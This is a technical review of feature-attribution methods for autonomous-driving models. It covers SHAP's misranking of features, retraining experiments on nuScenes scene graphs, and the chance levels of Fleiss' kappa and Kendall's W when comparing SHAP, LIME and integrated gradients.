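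Getting that evidence may make the attribution unnecessary. For a very small change, the plain gradient at the current input gives the right answer because it does not use a distant baseline. For larger changes, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model repeatedly on altered inputs, which they found can outperform many attribution methods that are more complex. In the example, two extra runs, with the pedestrian at 8 and 12 metres, would expose the second model.

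This theorem limits what a person can conclude from the scores of one method, but later papers have described it inaccurately. Caraker and colleagues write that it proves completeness and linearity cannot coexist, but SHAP has both. Sarpong and Commey take it to show that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements, and therefore that disagreement between methods is unavoidable. But the theorem would apply just as much if all complete and linear methods agreed perfectly.

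### Features that matter but score zero

Caraker and colleagues also cite Huang and Marques-Silva (2024) for showing that SHAP can misrank features when the inputs are yes/no variables. The rankings can be checked against a logical definition of relevance that does not depend on SHAP. A set of features is sufficient for a prediction if fixing their values guarantees the output, whatever values the other features take. A feature is irrelevant to the prediction if it belongs to no minimal sufficient set, meaning a sufficient set that would stop being sufficient if any feature were removed.

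A small driving model shows how Shapley values can violate this standard. Its two yes/no inputs are whether the car is crawling at walking pace and whether the lane is clear, and its output is a braking level from 0 to 4. If the car is crawling, the level is always 1. Otherwise, the level is 0 when the lane is clear and 4 when it is blocked. In the scene to be explained, the car is crawling and the lane is clear, so the level is 1. Crawling alone guarantees that output, so the state of the lane is irrelevant.

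Take as baseline the average over all four combinations, which is 1.5. Learning that the car is crawling changes the expected level to 1, while learning that the lane is clear changes it to 0.5. With both facts known, the level is 1. The Shapley values are therefore

$$\phi_{\text{crawling}} = \tfrac12\bigl[(1-1.5)+(1-0.5)\bigr] = 0, \qquad \phi_{\text{clear}} = \tfrac12\bigl[(0.5-1.5)+(1-1)\bigr] = -0.5.$$

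The feature that determines the output scores 0, and the irrelevant one gets all the credit.

Crawling's SHAP score of zero is mathematically correct, but a reader who takes it to mean that the model ignored crawling will be misled. SHAP divides the difference between this output and the average output among the features. Crawling lowers the expected level when the features are added in one order and raises it by the same amount in the other, so the two effects cancel.

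The result also depends on the baseline and value function. If the baseline is a car moving faster in a clear lane, crawling scores 1 and the clear lane scores 0, which agrees with the logical standard. If the baseline is a faster car in a blocked lane, crawling scores −1 and the clear lane −2, so the irrelevant feature's score is again larger in magnitude. The value function can also encode the logical standard directly, with $v(S)$ set to 1 if the features in $S$ guarantee the output and to 0 otherwise. Crawling then scores 1 and the clear lane 0, without any baseline. But checking a guarantee by brute force means trying every combination of the remaining features, which is quick for two yes/no inputs and infeasible for the pixels of six cameras.

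## Retraining experiments on driving scenes

Caraker and colleagues proved that equally good models may have different attributions, but a proof cannot establish how much models trained on real traffic differ. To measure this, Spieker and colleagues trained many models on the same recordings for *Rashomon in the Streets*, which they present as the first such measurement for predicting a vehicle's actions in real driving scenes. They found that attributions agreed moderately between boosted-tree models and very little between graph neural networks. The size of the effect is hard to judge, partly because both agreement statistics have chance levels that are easy to overlook.

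### How the graphs describe traffic

All the models take Qualitative Explainable Graphs as input. An edge joins any two objects that appear together in at least one frame, and it records their relations in broad categories for every frame. Spieker and colleagues use three kinds of relation, which Belmecheri, Gotlieb and colleagues (2024) explain in *Towards Trustworthy Automated Driving through Qualitative Scene Understanding and Explanations*:

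- **Distance.** A program measures the distance between the centres of the two objects' bounding boxes and compares it with fixed thresholds. The possible results are, for example, "very close", "close", "far" and "very far".
- **Trajectory.** This relation describes how the objects move with respect to each other, such as a car approaching a pedestrian who is standing still. It takes two successive frames to work out.
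- **Relative position.** Each object becomes a rectangle, which covers an interval along each of two axes. Two intervals can relate in 13 ways (one may end before the other starts, or lie entirely inside it), so two rectangles can relate in 13 × 13 = 169 ways.

A pedestrian walking towards the road might therefore be recorded as "far, far, close, close, very close" over five frames and count as approaching in all of them. Belmecheri and colleagues chose windows of five frames because earlier research had found 3 to 10 frames useful for predicting an action. They labelled each window with the vehicle's action in the last frame.

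The main appeal of these graphs is that they are easy to read. However, the categories discard detail such as exact speed, and the same relation enters the model once per frame, often with the same value each time. Similar redundancy let two models in the earlier pedestrian example make identical predictions from different frames.

### From a scene to a ranking of features

The recordings are 20-second videos from nuScenes. Spieker and colleagues sorted the behaviour of the ego vehicle (the car that made the recording) into 12 actions, each combining one of three directions (straight, left, right) with one of four speeds (fast, normal, slow, not moving). The human labels for relevant objects came from DriveLM. This left 2,131 five-frame scenes with both an action and a labelled object. The experiment treats the labelled object as the cause of the action, although the researchers acknowledge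 that real actions can have several causes, or causes that no sensor recorded.

For the boosted trees, a program keeps only the edges that touch the ego vehicle and splits them into a list, with one entry for each pair of the ego vehicle and another road user. A model built with LightGBM, a gradient-boosting library, scores every pair for each of the 12 actions. The model's predicted cause is the road user with the highest score for the action the ego vehicle took. A program then ranks that pair's 42 features by absolute SHAP value.

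The GNN is a modified version of one Belmecheri, Gotlieb and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Explainable Scene Understanding with Qualitative Representations and Graph Neural Networks*. It has two graph-attention layers, which learn how much weight to give each neighbour's information. For every road user, the original network joined three lists of numbers, one each for the ego vehicle, the road user and the edge between them, and used the result to classify the road user as relevant or irrelevant. Spieker and colleagues trained their version to predict the vehicle's action instead. Integrated gradients then identifies the object with the highest attribution for the action the vehicle actually took, even if the network predicted a different one. SHAP ranks 45 features for that object.

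This experiment uses the human labels only to score the models' chosen objects, not to train either kind of model. In the results below, a prediction is "correct" if the model chose the labelled object, whether or not it predicted the right action.

### Which models counted as equally good

Spieker and colleagues trained 100 boosted models, each on random subsets of the features and examples, and 116 GNNs with different random seeds. They kept every model that reached at least 95% of the best model's performance on the validation data. All 100 boosted models passed, and their performance differed by no more than 2%. Only 32 GNNs passed, so the GNNs evidently varied quite a lot in quality, and those 32 may well span the whole 5% range. If so, they are less closely matched in performance than the boosted models, which could account for some of the GNNs' greater disagreement.

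The selection rule is relative, and the paper gives no absolute performance for any of the models. Closely related models have performed poorly. When Belmecheri and colleagues (2024) trained gradient boosting to distinguish five actions, its recall (the share of cases of an action that it recognised) ranged from 16% to 43%. The average was 29%, while a model that ignored its input would average 20%. They attribute this to noise in the data. For example, a parked car appears in the training data under "stop", "cruise" and "steer right", depending on what the ego vehicle was doing. Belmecheri and colleagues trained a GNN directly on the relevance labels, using 2,465 graphs. It did better than a random forest (an F1 score of 27%, against 16%), but only about 18% of the objects it flagged had a relevance label.

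These scores do not transfer to *Rashomon in the Streets*, where the models had a different task, but they make it unsafe to assume that the "good" models there were good in absolute terms. Models that had learned nothing would also perform about as well as one another, and there would be no reason to expect their attributions to match. Models accurate enough to put in a car might agree more than the models in that paper did.

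### Agreement on the most important features

For each scene, every model ranks the features of its chosen object, and the top $k$ count as important. Fleiss' kappa measures how well the models agree on which features those are, regardless of their order:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}.$$

$P_o$ is the share of model pairs that classify a feature the same way (both as important or both as unimportant), averaged over all features. $P_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means that all the models pick the same features, and a kappa of 0 is supposed to mean that they agree no more than random choices would.

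Spieker and colleagues computed kappa for every $k$ from 1 to 20. The trees and the GNNs had similar values at $k = 1$. For larger $k$, the trees' agreement was higher and fairly steady, while the GNNs' declined. Spieker and colleagues report kappas of 0.6 to 0.9 for the most influential features, which they call reassuring.

Whether it is depends on $P_e$. In Fleiss' original version, $P_e$ accounts for the fact that only $k$ of the $n$ features can be important, so random choices get a kappa of 0. But Spieker and colleagues cite a variant by Randolph (2005), which fixes $P_e$ at 1/2 by assuming that chance assigns a feature to either category with equal probability. Their description mentions both the overall distribution of the classifications and a uniform distribution, so it is unclear which version they used. Their archived code should show which.

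The choice makes a large difference. Two models that pick $k$ features at random agree about a given feature with probability $(k/n)^2 + (1-k/n)^2$. With $P_e = 1/2$, their expected kappa is

$$\frac{(k/n)^2 + (1-k/n)^2 - \tfrac12}{\tfrac12} = \left(1 - \frac{2k}{n}\right)^2.$$

The paper contains neither this formula nor the values that follow from it:

| Expected kappa for random choices, if $P_e = 1/2$ | k = 1 | k = 3 | k = 5 | k = 10 | k = 20 |
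|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 features (trees) | 0.91 | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.27 | 0.00 |
| 45 features (GNNs) | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.31 | 0.01 |

The values for small $k$ are so high because, even when two models have different important features, dozens of other features are unimportant for both. At $k = 1$, kappa would be about 0.9 even if every model had a different important feature.

If the reported kappa is Randolph's version, the similar values at $k = 1$ are uninformative, and the GNNs' declining curve is roughly what random rankings would produce. The same kappa would also reflect very different amounts of agreement depending on $k$. For the trees, a kappa of 0.6 at $k = 5$ would mean that two models share an average of 0.8 features among their top five, hardly more than the 0.6 expected by chance. At $k = 10$, it would mean 5.8 shared features out of ten, against 2.4 by chance. If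 the reported kappa is Fleiss' version, values of 0.6 to 0.9 show substantial agreement at any $k$.

The result for the trees is better supported than the one for the GNNs. If the trees' kappa stays fairly level while the chance level falls or stays at 0, the trees must agree more often than expected by chance over most of the range.

### Agreement on the whole ranking

Kendall's W uses the order of all the features. Add up the ranks that the $m$ models give to each of the $n$ features, and let $S$ be the sum of the squared differences between these totals and their mean. Then

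$$W = \frac{12\,S}{m^2\,(n^3 - n)}.$$

Identical rankings push the totals as far apart as they can go, which makes W equal to 1. If the rankings have little in common, high and low ranks cancel out, the totals are close together, and W is near 0. Spieker and colleagues report these values over the scenes:

| Models | Choices included | Mean W | Standard deviation | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
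| Boosted trees | All | 0.32 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.61 |
| Boosted trees | Correct object only | 0.40 | 0.07 | 0.24 | 0.61 |
| GNNs | All | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.24 |
| GNNs | Correct object only | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.03 | 1.00 |

W has a chance level too, and it depends on the number of models. Random rankings by $m$ models have an expected W of $1/m$, which is 0.01 for 100 trees and 0.03 for 32 GNNs. One can remove this dependence by converting W into the average rank correlation between two models, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones:

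$$\bar r = \frac{mW - 1}{m - 1}.$$

Over all choices, this conversion, which again is not in the paper, gives about 0.31 for the trees and 0.04 for the GNNs, so the GNNs' rankings are almost unrelated to each other. Comparing the raw W values therefore understates the gap between the two kinds of model.

However, an average correlation of 0.31 can arise even when models agree on the top features, because W gives a swap between 30th and 31st place as much weight as a swap between first and second. If all 100 tree models put the same five features at the top, in the same order, and ranked the other 37 at random, W would be 0.32, exactly the reported mean. This cannot be what happened, since kappa would then be 1 at $k = 5$. But much of the trees' disagreement may still concern features with negligible scores, and a safety engineer would care far more about disagreement over the top few.

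The apparent improvement for correct choices is doubtful for the GNNs. Spieker and colleagues take the rise in W from 0.07 to 0.14 to mean that agreement doubles when the networks choose the labelled object. But the number of networks that choose it varies from scene to scene, and the W expected by chance rises as that number falls. Seven GNNs with random rankings have an expected W of 0.14, and a single GNN has a W of 1 because there is no other ranking to compare it with. The maximum of 1.00, which the paper presents as perfect agreement, may come from a scene where only one network was correct.

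Chance alone could reproduce the reported averages. If one GNN were correct in 4% of the scenes and ten were correct in the others, and all of them ranked the features at random, the mean W would be 0.14 and the standard deviation 0.18. The actual number of correct GNNs per scene must have varied more than this, but the paper does not report it. Without those counts, readers cannot tell whether the GNNs agreed any better on the scenes they got right.

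The kappa results suggest that the GNNs agreed less about the top features when they chose the labelled object. Kappa compares models in pairs, so its chance level does not change with the number of models.

Group size could also explain the trees' rise in W from 0.32 to 0.40. If the rank correlation stayed at 0.31, eight models would have an expected W of 0.40. For the trees, however, kappa was also somewhat higher among correct choices at large $k$, so at least part of the improvement is probably real.

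### Attributions for different objects

Even a real improvement may not support Spieker and colleagues' suggestion that the trees reason more consistently when they are right. Each model's attributions describe the object it chose. If one model chooses a pedestrian and another a truck, the experiment compares a ranking for the pedestrian with a ranking for the truck, which would probably differ even if one model had produced both. Models that choose correctly have mostly chosen the same object, so their rankings are easier to compare, and that alone could raise their agreement.

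The figures for all choices thus combine disagreement about which road user mattered with disagreement about which of its features mattered. Computing every model's attributions for the labelled object, whether or not the model chose it, would separate the two. The paper also does not report how often the models chose the same object. This would be at least as relevant to safety as the order of the features, since an engineer is likely to ask what the car reacted to before asking whether the object's distance or direction counted for more.

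Spieker and colleagues say in their abstract that they measured agreement both within and between the two classes of model, but they report results only for agreement within each class. A comparison between the classes would have been hard to interpret anyway, because the features and the technique for selecting objects also differ between them.

The experiment covers only one kind of tree model and one GNN architecture, and their sources of randomness differed, so it does not show that retraining affects the attributions of neural networks more than those of trees in general. The boosted models varied because each was trained on random subsets of the features and examples. The GNNs started from different random weights, and boosted trees have no equivalent of these.

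### Retraining experiments outside driving

Spieker and colleagues name *An Empirical Evaluation of the Rashomon Effect in Explainable Machine Learning* (Müller, Toborek and colleagues, 2023) as the study closest to theirs. Müller and colleagues trained 100 small neural networks on each of three tabular datasets (varieties of dry bean, breast tumours and radar signals) and 20 larger ones on news texts. All the networks for a dataset were trained on the same examples in the same order, so they differed only in their initial weights. Müller and colleagues kept those within 5% of the best accuracy, which left 99 for the beans, 100 for the tumours, 51 for the radar signals and all 20 for the news texts. Spieker and colleagues describe these networks as having perfect scores on their training data, but the selection rule did not require that, and mean accuracy on held-out data was between 0.86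 and 0.95.

The networks for each dataset had almost the same outputs. The average distance between two networks' class probabilities was at most about 0.03, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1. Müller and colleagues then compared attributions from five methods, using only inputs for which both networks predicted the same class. When they counted how many top features two networks shared, they found large differences in nearly all cases. When they compared the sizes of the scores instead, they found smaller differences for gradient-based methods on the simpler tabular datasets. The two measures can give different results because a tiny change in scores can reorder features that are nearly tied. Spieker and colleagues used only rankings, so their results may look worse than if they had compared scores.

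Müller and colleagues also measured sampling error by running the same attribution method repeatedly on the same network and input. KernelSHAP, a version of SHAP that estimates Shapley values by fitting a regression to sampled subsets of features, varied greatly between runs when it used few samples. For the tumour data, with 30 features, the average distance between runs was about 80,000 with 25 samples, 0.45 with 50 and 0.21 with 125. The first value is probably so large because 25 samples are too few to determine 30 scores.

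Captum, the software library that Müller and colleagues used, defaults to 25 samples. For their driving experiment, Spieker and colleagues used the same library to explain inputs with 42 or 45 features, but they do not state which version of SHAP they ran or how many samples it took. If they ran KernelSHAP with few samples, some of the disagreement attributed to the models would be sampling noise. Running SHAP twice on the same GNN and comparing the two rankings would show how much of it is noise.

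Initial weights appear to be the main source of the variation that training introduces, at least for tabular data. In the preprint *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) trained pools of 100 networks on three tabular datasets (spoken letters, handwritten digits and artificial waveforms) and two sets of small images. The networks in a pool differed only in their initial weights, only in the order of the training data, only in dropout (which switches off random units during training), or in all three. They applied four attribution methods, including integrated gradients, and calculated the share of top features that two networks had in common whenever both predicted the same class for an input.

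On the tabular datasets, networks with different initial weights generally had the least similar attributions. Attributions were nearly as dissimilar in the pools where everything varied, but more alike when only the data order or the dropout changed. The pattern was broadly the same for all four methods. On the image datasets, the source of randomness made much less difference. Apicella and colleagues suggest that this is partly because the top 10% of a colour image comprises about 307 values, which makes accidental matches more likely. This cannot be right as stated, because two random selections of 10% share a tenth of their entries on average, whether they contain 6 values or 307.

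Another weakness of the experiment is that all the pools with varying data order or dropout used the same initial weights. They show how far networks drift apart from that one starting point, and another might have given a different result. The finding also carries a practical risk, because a developer who reuses the same initial weights for every version may get attributions that are more stable under retraining but no more faithful.

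Networks with similar accuracy could also differ in their predictions. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the networks had a mean accuracy of about 86%, with a standard deviation of half a percentage point or less. Yet for up to about half of the test images, at least two networks in the selected group predicted different classes. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, the share of such images was typically below 20%. An image counts even if only one network's prediction differs from the rest, so two networks picked at random would disagree much less often.

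Spieker and colleagues suggest that a tolerance tighter than 5% might make their models more comparable. The image results give little reason to expect a tighter tolerance to help much. When Apicella and colleagues widened theirs from 0.1 to 3 percentage points of accuracy, the overlap between attributions on the image datasets hardly changed. However, neither they nor Müller and colleagues used driving data or networks that work on graphs.

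### Is the ambiguity inherent in the problem?

Spieker and colleagues propose two causes for the disagreement between their retrained models. One is symmetry in the data, meaning that several features support a decision equally well. In their example, a car could be stopping for a person on the crossing or for a ball rolling into the street. But this example is about which object mattered, while kappa and W measure agreement about the features of a chosen object.

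The redundancy between frames fits the measurements better and could explain the GNNs' results on its own. The paper does not list the 45 features, but suppose they are nine relations, each recorded in five frames. Suppose also that every GNN ranks the nine relations in the same order, relies on one frame for each relation, picked by chance during training, and gives the other 36 features negligible scores in random order. The average rank correlation between two such networks would be about 0.002, and W for 32 of them would be 0.03. This is lower than the 0.07 in the experiment, even though all the networks use the same information about the other road user. Summing the five scores for each relation before ranking would raise W to 1.

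GNNs that rely on quite different relations could also have a W of 0.07. The two possibilities have different implications for safety. Whether a model uses a pedestrian's distance at all matters a good deal, but whether it takes that distance from the fourth frame or the fifth rarely matters much unless the pedestrian moves suddenly. Grouping the scores by relation would take little work and would help distinguish the two possibilities, but the paper reports no such analysis.

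The other proposed cause is overparameterization. A network with many more parameters than the task requires can compute the same predictions in many ways, and training may settle on any of them. As support, the authors note that the boosted models stop growing once their performance levels off, whereas the size of a GNN is fixed before training. The GNNs did agree less than the trees, but the experiment includes only one size of GNN, so it cannot show that size was responsible. The authors also include models that are too small in this category, because such models may always rely on the same few features. However, that would be more likely to increase agreement than to reduce it.

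Their abstract makes the stronger claim that the ambiguity is "an inherent property of the problem" and not just an artifact of modelling. Both kinds of model disagreed to some extent, which supports this claim. But one of the two proposed causes, overparameterization, is itself an artifact of modelling, so it fits poorly with the conclusion. The large gap between the trees and the GNNs also suggests that modelling choices have a considerable effect.

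The input format is another such choice. Sorting distances into a few classes makes neighbouring frames look identical more often than they are. With exact distances and speeds, the recordings might contain enough information to favour one feature over another. More recordings might have the same effect, since 2,131 scenes are not many. Apicella and colleagues cite Poiret and colleagues (2023), who found that explanations from equally good models became more consistent as the training set grew. If that also happens with driving scenes, some of the ambiguity is due to a shortage of data. To show that the ambiguity is inherent, a study would have to find that the disagreement persists as the dataset grows, with more than one input format and with models that perform well in absolute terms.

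Spieker and colleagues argue from their results that one should ask what reasons a good model could have for a prediction, rather than why a particular model made it. This is a sensible question for a developer who is still choosing between candidate models, and *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb, 2026) has since proposed tests to help with that choice. An engineer responsible for a car already on the road needs to know why the deployed model made its prediction. Finding that retrained models have different attributions does not show that the deployed model's attribution is wrong.

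## Disagreement between attribution methods on the same model

An engineer who examines only the deployed model avoids the effects of retraining but still has to choose an attribution method. SHAP, LIME and integrated gradients often rank features differently for the same decision. Sampling error explains part of the disagreement, but much of the rest arises because the methods measure different quantities, so two conflicting rankings can both be correct.

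### Six measures of agreement

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) named this problem in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. They interviewed 25 data scientists at technology and financial companies in the United States who used attribution methods daily. Twenty-two almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 (84%) had often seen the results disagree. Twenty-four said that scores from different methods cannot be compared directly, since methods such as LIME and SHAP define them differently. The interviewees cared about which features ranked highest, in what order, and whether each feature pushed the prediction up or down.

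Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into six measures. Let $T_a$ and $T_b$ be the sets of $k$ features to which methods $a$ and $b$ give the largest scores, ignoring sign. *Feature agreement* is the share that the two sets have in common:

$$\frac{|T_a \cap T_b|}{k}.$$

Three measures are stricter. *Rank agreement* counts a shared feature only if it has the same position in both rankings, *sign agreement* only if it has the same sign, and *signed rank agreement* only if it has both. The remaining two measures apply to any set of features the user picks. *Rank correlation* is Spearman's coefficient, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed ones. *Pairwise rank agreement* is the share of feature pairs that both methods put in the same order.

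Suppose that two methods return these scores for one braking decision:

| Feature | SHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian's distance | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Pedestrian's speed | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Car's own speed | 0.15 | −0.20 |
| Rain | −0.05 | 0.10 |

With $k = 3$, both methods pick the same three features, so feature agreement is 1. Only the car's own speed has the same position in both rankings, so rank agreement is 1/3. The methods give speed different signs, so sign agreement is 2/3 and signed rank agreement is 0. Over all four features, rank correlation is 0.8 and pairwise rank agreement is 5/6. A report that two methods "disagree" therefore means little without the measure used. The measures also have different chance levels. For random rankings of $n$ features, the expected feature agreement is $k/n$ (0.75 here), while the expected rank agreement is $1/n$.

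### Results for tables, text and images

Krishna and colleagues compared six methods: LIME, KernelSHAP, integrated gradients, the plain gradient, SmoothGrad (which averages the gradients over many noisy copies of the input) and gradient × input (which multiplies each gradient by the feature's value). They increased the number of samples until the attributions barely changed, or used far more samples than earlier work recommended, so sampling error should account for little of the disagreement.

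For tabular data, Krishna and colleagues used COMPAS, which has seven features describing criminal defendants, and a credit dataset with 20 features. On a neural network trained on COMPAS, feature agreement and pairwise rank agreement were somewhat higher than the other measures. Chance explains part of this, because they compared the top five of seven features, and two random selections of five would have an expected feature agreement of 0.71. For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the rank correlation was negative for several defendants. Disagreement was generally stronger on the credit data, which they suggest is due to the larger number of features. Some of the drop in rank agreement would occur even with random rankings, because their expected agreement falls from 1/7 to 1/20.

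Attribution methods disagreed severely on a network that sorts news texts by topic, with rank agreement among the top 11 words below 0.1 in most cases. Methods could still highlight some of the same words. For example, the plain gradient and gradient × input shared 61% of their top words.

On images, agreement depended heavily on which methods were compared. LIME and KernelSHAP scored the same groups of neighbouring pixels and agreed closely, with a feature agreement of 0.95 and a rank correlation of 0.90. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad scored individual pixels, and their rank correlation was 0.001. Krishna and colleagues infer that the size of the image regions may matter. But the two comparisons also involved different methods, so the experiment cannot show whether region size or the choice of methods caused the difference.

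The evidence on boosted trees is limited because gradient-based methods do not work on trees, which left only LIME and KernelSHAP to compare. These two methods disagreed about as much as they did on random forests.

### How users chose between explanations

In a separate online study, Krishna and colleagues showed pairs of attributions for the COMPAS network, some conflicting and some matching, to 25 people from universities and companies. When participants saw a disagreement, they chose KernelSHAP in 66.7% of the cases where it was an option, and gradient × input in 7.0%. They explained these choices by citing a method's theory or publication date in a third of their answers, a better match with intuition in 32%, and the rule that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data in 23%.

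Fourteen participants had encountered such disagreements in their own work. Seven used personal rules of thumb, five described no way to resolve the conflict, and two proposed measuring which attribution was more faithful. The paper's main figure of 86% for arbitrary or absent strategies is therefore 12 people. None of the reported tasks concerned driving, but the habit of trusting intuition would be risky there because it favours the more plausible attribution, whether or not it is faithful.

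### Methods that measure different things

Krishna and colleagues suggest that disagreement may grow with model complexity because complex models are harder to approximate. But the plain gradient and integrated gradients also disagreed strongly on logistic regression, a model simple enough to read directly. A linear model shows why. Suppose a car's braking score is 0.02 times its speed in metres per second plus 0.3 times the number of pedestrians near the crossing. The car is travelling at 20 m/s with one pedestrian near the crossing. The averages in the data are 18 m/s and 0.2 pedestrians.

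| Quantity | Speed | Pedestrians |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.02 | 0.30 |
| Gradient × input | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| SHAP, or integrated gradients from the average scene | 0.04 | 0.24 |

Every number is correct. The gradient measures the effect of one more unit of each feature, so the value for speed would change if speed were in km/h. Gradient × input measures each feature's contribution relative to a stationary car with no pedestrians. SHAP measures the contribution relative to average traffic, and the car's speed scores low because it is close to average.

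Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, group attribution methods for neural networks by what they measure. The plain gradient and SmoothGrad measure sensitivity. Gradient × input and most forms of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) measure contributions relative to a fixed reference, usually zero. LRP passes the output backwards through the network and divides it among the units of each layer. Integrated gradients lets the user choose the reference, while Shapley-based methods average over many references taken from the data. This grouping accounts for a pattern in the results of Krishna and colleagues, where the gradient agreed with SmoothGrad, and gradient × input agreed with integrated gradients, but the two pairs disagreed with each other.

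To find out how much of the disagreement is error, Koenen and Wright trained networks on artificial data in which the outcome was a sum of known effects, one per feature. For each feature, they correlated the attributions with the true effects over 1,000 test examples, and repeated this 200 times. When the features were centred on zero, the attributions from most methods correlated strongly with the true effects. The exceptions were the sensitivity methods and a form of LRP that weights positive and negative contributions differently. Koenen and Wright conclude that different baselines cause most of the disagreement.

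However, adding a constant such as 5 to all of one feature's scores doesn't change their correlation with the true effects, but it may move that feature to the top of every ranking. Koenen and Wright acknowledge that their comparison doesn't account for such shifts, so an engineer reading the ranking for a single scene still faces the problem.

The best method also depended on the task. In another simulation, only 10 of 20 features affected the outcome, and the researchers checked whether those 10 received the largest scores. The plain gradient, which had estimated individual contributions poorly, separated relevant from irrelevant features almost perfectly when the effects were linear. Neither simulation included correlated features or interactions (cases where one feature's effect depends on another), both of which are common in driving scenes.

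### The braking rule under other scores

Interactions can produce disagreement even with a common baseline. Take again the model that brakes only if a pedestrian is both close and approaching, in a scene where both conditions hold:

| Calculation | Close | Approaching |
|---|---|---|
| Remove one feature at a time | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley values, baseline neither close nor approaching | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Shapley values, baseline approaching but not close | 1 | 0 |
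| Shapley values, baseline close but not approaching | 0 | 1 |

Removing either feature alone changes the output from 1 to 0, so each scores 1. The scores add up to 2 because each feature gets full credit for an effect that needs both. If the baseline is a pedestrian who is approaching but not yet close, only closeness differs between the baseline and the scene, so it receives all the credit.

Two methods together can reveal more than either alone, and in this example their disagreement shows how the two features work together. When the baseline contains neither condition, the Shapley values are 0.5 each whether braking requires both conditions, either condition is enough, or the model adds 0.5 for each. Removal scores distinguish the three cases. They are 1 each if braking requires both conditions, 0.5 each in the additive model, and 0 each if either condition is enough, because the other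 condition keeps the brakes on.

Sarpong and Commey argue that it usually makes no sense to ask which of two conflicting attributions is correct, since choosing a method means choosing which mathematical properties to keep. That holds for the rows of the table. But an attribution is still wrong if the method fails to compute its own target quantity, as KernelSHAP does with too few samples. Some scores are also more useful than others for answering a specific question. For example, if an engineer wants to know whether the car would still brake for a stationary pedestrian, the relevant score is the removal score for "approaching".

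### Absent features in boosted trees

How SHAP treats absent features in boosted trees can shift credit between correlated parts of a scene. The interventional value function described earlier fills in absent features independently of the rest, while the conditional one accounts for the correlations between them. Boosted-tree software also offers path-dependent TreeSHAP, a shortcut that follows both branches at a split on an absent feature and weights each by the share of training examples that took it.

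Suppose that a pedestrian is close in 20% of the recordings, approaching in 20%, and both in 16%. Knowing that a pedestrian is close therefore raises the probability that the pedestrian is approaching from 20% to 80%. For a scene in which both conditions hold, measured against the average output over the recordings, the Shapley values are:

| Model | Treatment of absent features | Close | Approaching |
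|---|---|---|---|
| Brakes if close | Independent | 0.80 | 0 |
| Brakes if close | Conditional | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Brakes if close | Path-dependent | 0.80 | 0 |
| Brakes if close and approaching | Independent | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Brakes if close and approaching | Conditional | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Brakes if close and approaching | Path-dependent, tree tests "close" first | 0.72 | 0.12 |
| Brakes if close and approaching | Path-dependent, tree tests "approaching" first | 0.12 | 0.72 |

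The conditional version gives "approaching" a score of 0.30 in a model that never uses it, because an approaching pedestrian is probably close. In a safety case, someone could wrongly cite that score as evidence that the car takes the pedestrian's movement into account. The independent version avoids this mistake, but it runs the model on unrealistic combinations of inputs.

The path-dependent results for the second model are the most troubling because the two trees brake in exactly the same scenes, yet their rankings are reversed. If a tree tests "close" first, the training examples at its second split are all close pedestrians, so the shortcut uses the conditional probability of 80% there but the overall share of 20% at the first split. The scores therefore depend on the order of the tests as well as on what the model computes. If Spieker and colleagues used this version for their boosted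 trees, some of the disagreement they found between retrained models may come only from the order of the splits.

### Comparisons on lane changes and camera images

In *Traffic Scene-Informed Attribution of Autonomous Driving Decisions*, Shi, Li and colleagues compared attribution methods on two driving networks. One predicts whether a car on a German motorway will stay in its lane, move left or move right, based on statistics about that car and seven surrounding vehicles. The other uses a camera image to choose whether to continue forward, brake, turn left or turn right.

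They tested two variants of LRP (PRCA and WB-LRP), two methods that integrate gradients along a path (IDGI and SAMP) and two based on Shapley values (SVCE and PropShap). On the camera network, they used Guided Grad-CAM instead of SVCE. Their own method also integrates gradients, but it optimises both the path and the baseline. For the lane-change network, it searches for a baseline at which the predicted manoeuvre scores about 0.3, just below the one-third that each of the three manoeuvres would get in a tie.

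The table gives two of their five measures. Sensitivity-n correlates the total score of a group of features with the change in output when the group is removed, so higher is better. MoRF tracks the decision score as features are removed from most to least important, so lower is better.

| Method | Lane change: sensitivity-n | Lane change: MoRF | Camera: sensitivity-n | Camera: MoRF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
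| PRCA | 0.623 | 0.179 | 0.739 | 0.162 |
| WB-LRP | 0.551 | 0.199 | 0.719 | 0.189 |
| IDGI | 0.561 | 0.187 | 0.741 | 0.159 |
| SVCE | 0.512 | 0.192 | – | – |
| Guided Grad-CAM | – | – | 0.604 | 0.251 |
| PropShap | 0.627 | 0.167 | 0.734 | 0.165 |
| SAMP | 0.642 | 0.152 | 0.779 | 0.125 |
| Shi and colleagues | 0.685 | 0.134 | 0.822 | 0.136 |
| Same, zero baseline | 0.626 | 0.166 | 0.747 | 0.158 |
| Same, uniform-noise baseline | 0.581 | 0.174 | 0.707 | 0.182 |
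| Same, Gaussian-noise baseline | 0.605 | 0.162 | 0.732 | 0.147 |

Changing only the baseline moved sensitivity-n on the lane-change network from 0.581 to 0.685. This difference is nearly as large as the gap between the worst and best of the six existing methods (0.512 to 0.642), which supports Koenen and Wright's emphasis on baselines. No simple baseline was best in every case. On the camera network, zero gave the better sensitivity-n and Gaussian noise gave the better MoRF.

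These figures measure faithfulness, not agreement between methods. PRCA and IDGI have almost the same scores on the camera network but may highlight different parts of the image. The comparison may also favour the method that did best on most measures, because Shi and colleagues designed it and adapted its rivals themselves. *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025), a survey of LIME variants, describes a similar problem, in which researchers often compare a new variant only with the original LIME and select metrics that confirm its advantages.

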